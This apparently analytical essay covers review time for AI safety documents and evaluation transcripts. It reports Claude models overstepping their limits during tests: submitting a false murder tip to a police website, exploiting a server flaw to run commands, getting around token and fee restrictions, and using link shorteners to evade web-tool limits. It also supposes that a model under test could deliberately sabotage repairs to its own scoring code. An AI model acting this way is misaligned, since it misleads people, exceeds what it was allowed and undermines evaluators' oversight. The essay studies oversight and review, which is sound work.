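On July 18, 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. Their records showed that it had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

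The instructions told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. No line in the instructions was wrong, so a reviewer would have had to notice that a rule was missing. Reviewers can in principle do this, since incompleteness was one of the most common defects that JPL's inspectors found. None of the published accounts attributes the omission or the delay to hurried review.

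Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, places the tip in one of four groups of unintended actions. Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some cases involved US government agency websites. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for all its internal tests.

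The tip may have gone unnoticed partly because of its low severity. Reviewers searching for break-ins can miss a polite message on a public form, even if their search covers the right transcripts. They find more when they also read some runs without looking for a particular fault, though they can read only a tiny share of the runs.

### How much time developers allow

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, who described less thorough tests with fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for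 GPT-4 in 2023. These articles all retell the same report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

OpenAI replied that it had shortened the process by making its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Automation could well have made the tests faster to run, and testers can reuse much of their work because later models resemble earlier ones. But automation is less helpful when someone has to decide whether a surprising score reflects the model or a fault in the test. The report also doesn't show how much of the remaining time went to reviewing results, or whether anyone missed an error as a result.

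More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, which has a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical analysis of the card, the section explains that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for evaluating Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledged a risk that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure its abilities.

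Suppose that a scoring program crashes two days before a deadline, and the model under test writes the repair. If the repair wrongly rejects some correct answers, the model will seem less capable than it is. The error could be accidental or, in the worst case, deliberate. An engineer with enough time could check the repair by rescoring old transcripts with known scores, but a hurried engineer might approve it because the crashes have stopped. There is no evidence that Opus 4.6 interfered with its evaluation, but the example shows why a reviewer other than the model being scored should check repairs to scoring code.

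Later safety documents raise a related problem. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the models Anthropic uses to judge test results come largely from the same family as the model they are judging. Agreement between them may therefore reflect shared mistaken assumptions. Using a different developer's model for some of the judging would reduce this risk, but it would take more work and give an outside company's system access to unpublished results.

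Developers can also review safety documents without the time pressure of a launch. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed models that Anthropic had already released, and the company published it with an internal review and an independent review by METR. METR's investigation of the break-ins was initially planned for eight weeks, and Anthropic said it could take as long as needed. In such cases reviewers have time to examine the evidence in depth, but their findings come too late to delay a release.

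### How long a careful reading would take

The contents list of the Opus 4.6 card runs to page 212. JPL's figures give a rough estimate of the time needed to inspect such a document thoroughly. Its teams found about 17 defects in 35.4 pages and spent an average of 1.1 staff hours finding each one, or roughly 0.53 staff hours per page. At that rate, 212 pages would take 113 staff hours. JPL's limit of 40 pages per meeting would require six meetings.

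Suppose the reviewers also read a random sample of 300 transcripts, which has a 95 percent chance of including at least one example of a problem that affects 1 percent of runs. At 20 minutes each, this takes another 100 hours. Twenty minutes is enough to read a short conversation, but hardly enough for the runs in which Claude broke into real systems, because the model worked for 10 to 34 hours in those.

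| Task | Staff hours | Working days for five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect all 212 pages | 113 | 3.8 |
| Read 300 transcripts | 100 | 3.3 |
| Both | 213 | 7.1 |

The last column assumes six hours of careful reading per person per day. If the developer leaves three days between the last test and the release, the team has 90 hours, so it must either read 2.4 times as fast or skip more than half of the material.

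At JPL's average density, the document would contain about 100 defects, which would take another 50 hours to fix. System cards may well have fewer defects than JPL's drafts, but some take much longer to fix, because a fault in a test can mean running it again.

The reviewers could start earlier with the sections that are ready, although results for the final version of the model will arrive last. They could also begin with the parts that matter most to the release decision. In the Opus 4.6 card, the alignment assessment and the tests for dangerous abilities take up about 106 pages. Inspecting only those pages would take 57 hours, or about two days for the five reviewers. They would still need more than three days for the transcripts.

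Even on a generous schedule, people can't reliably find very rare events by reading transcripts at random. The first three break-ins involved 6 of 141,006 runs. A random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 1.3 percent chance of including at least one of those six. For a 95 percent chance, reviewers would have had to read about 55,000 transcripts, which would take more than 18,000 hours at 20 minutes each. The open connection probably left signs in other runs too, which would have made it easier to notice than the break-ins. Trying to load a website from the test machine before the first run would have been an even easier way to find it.
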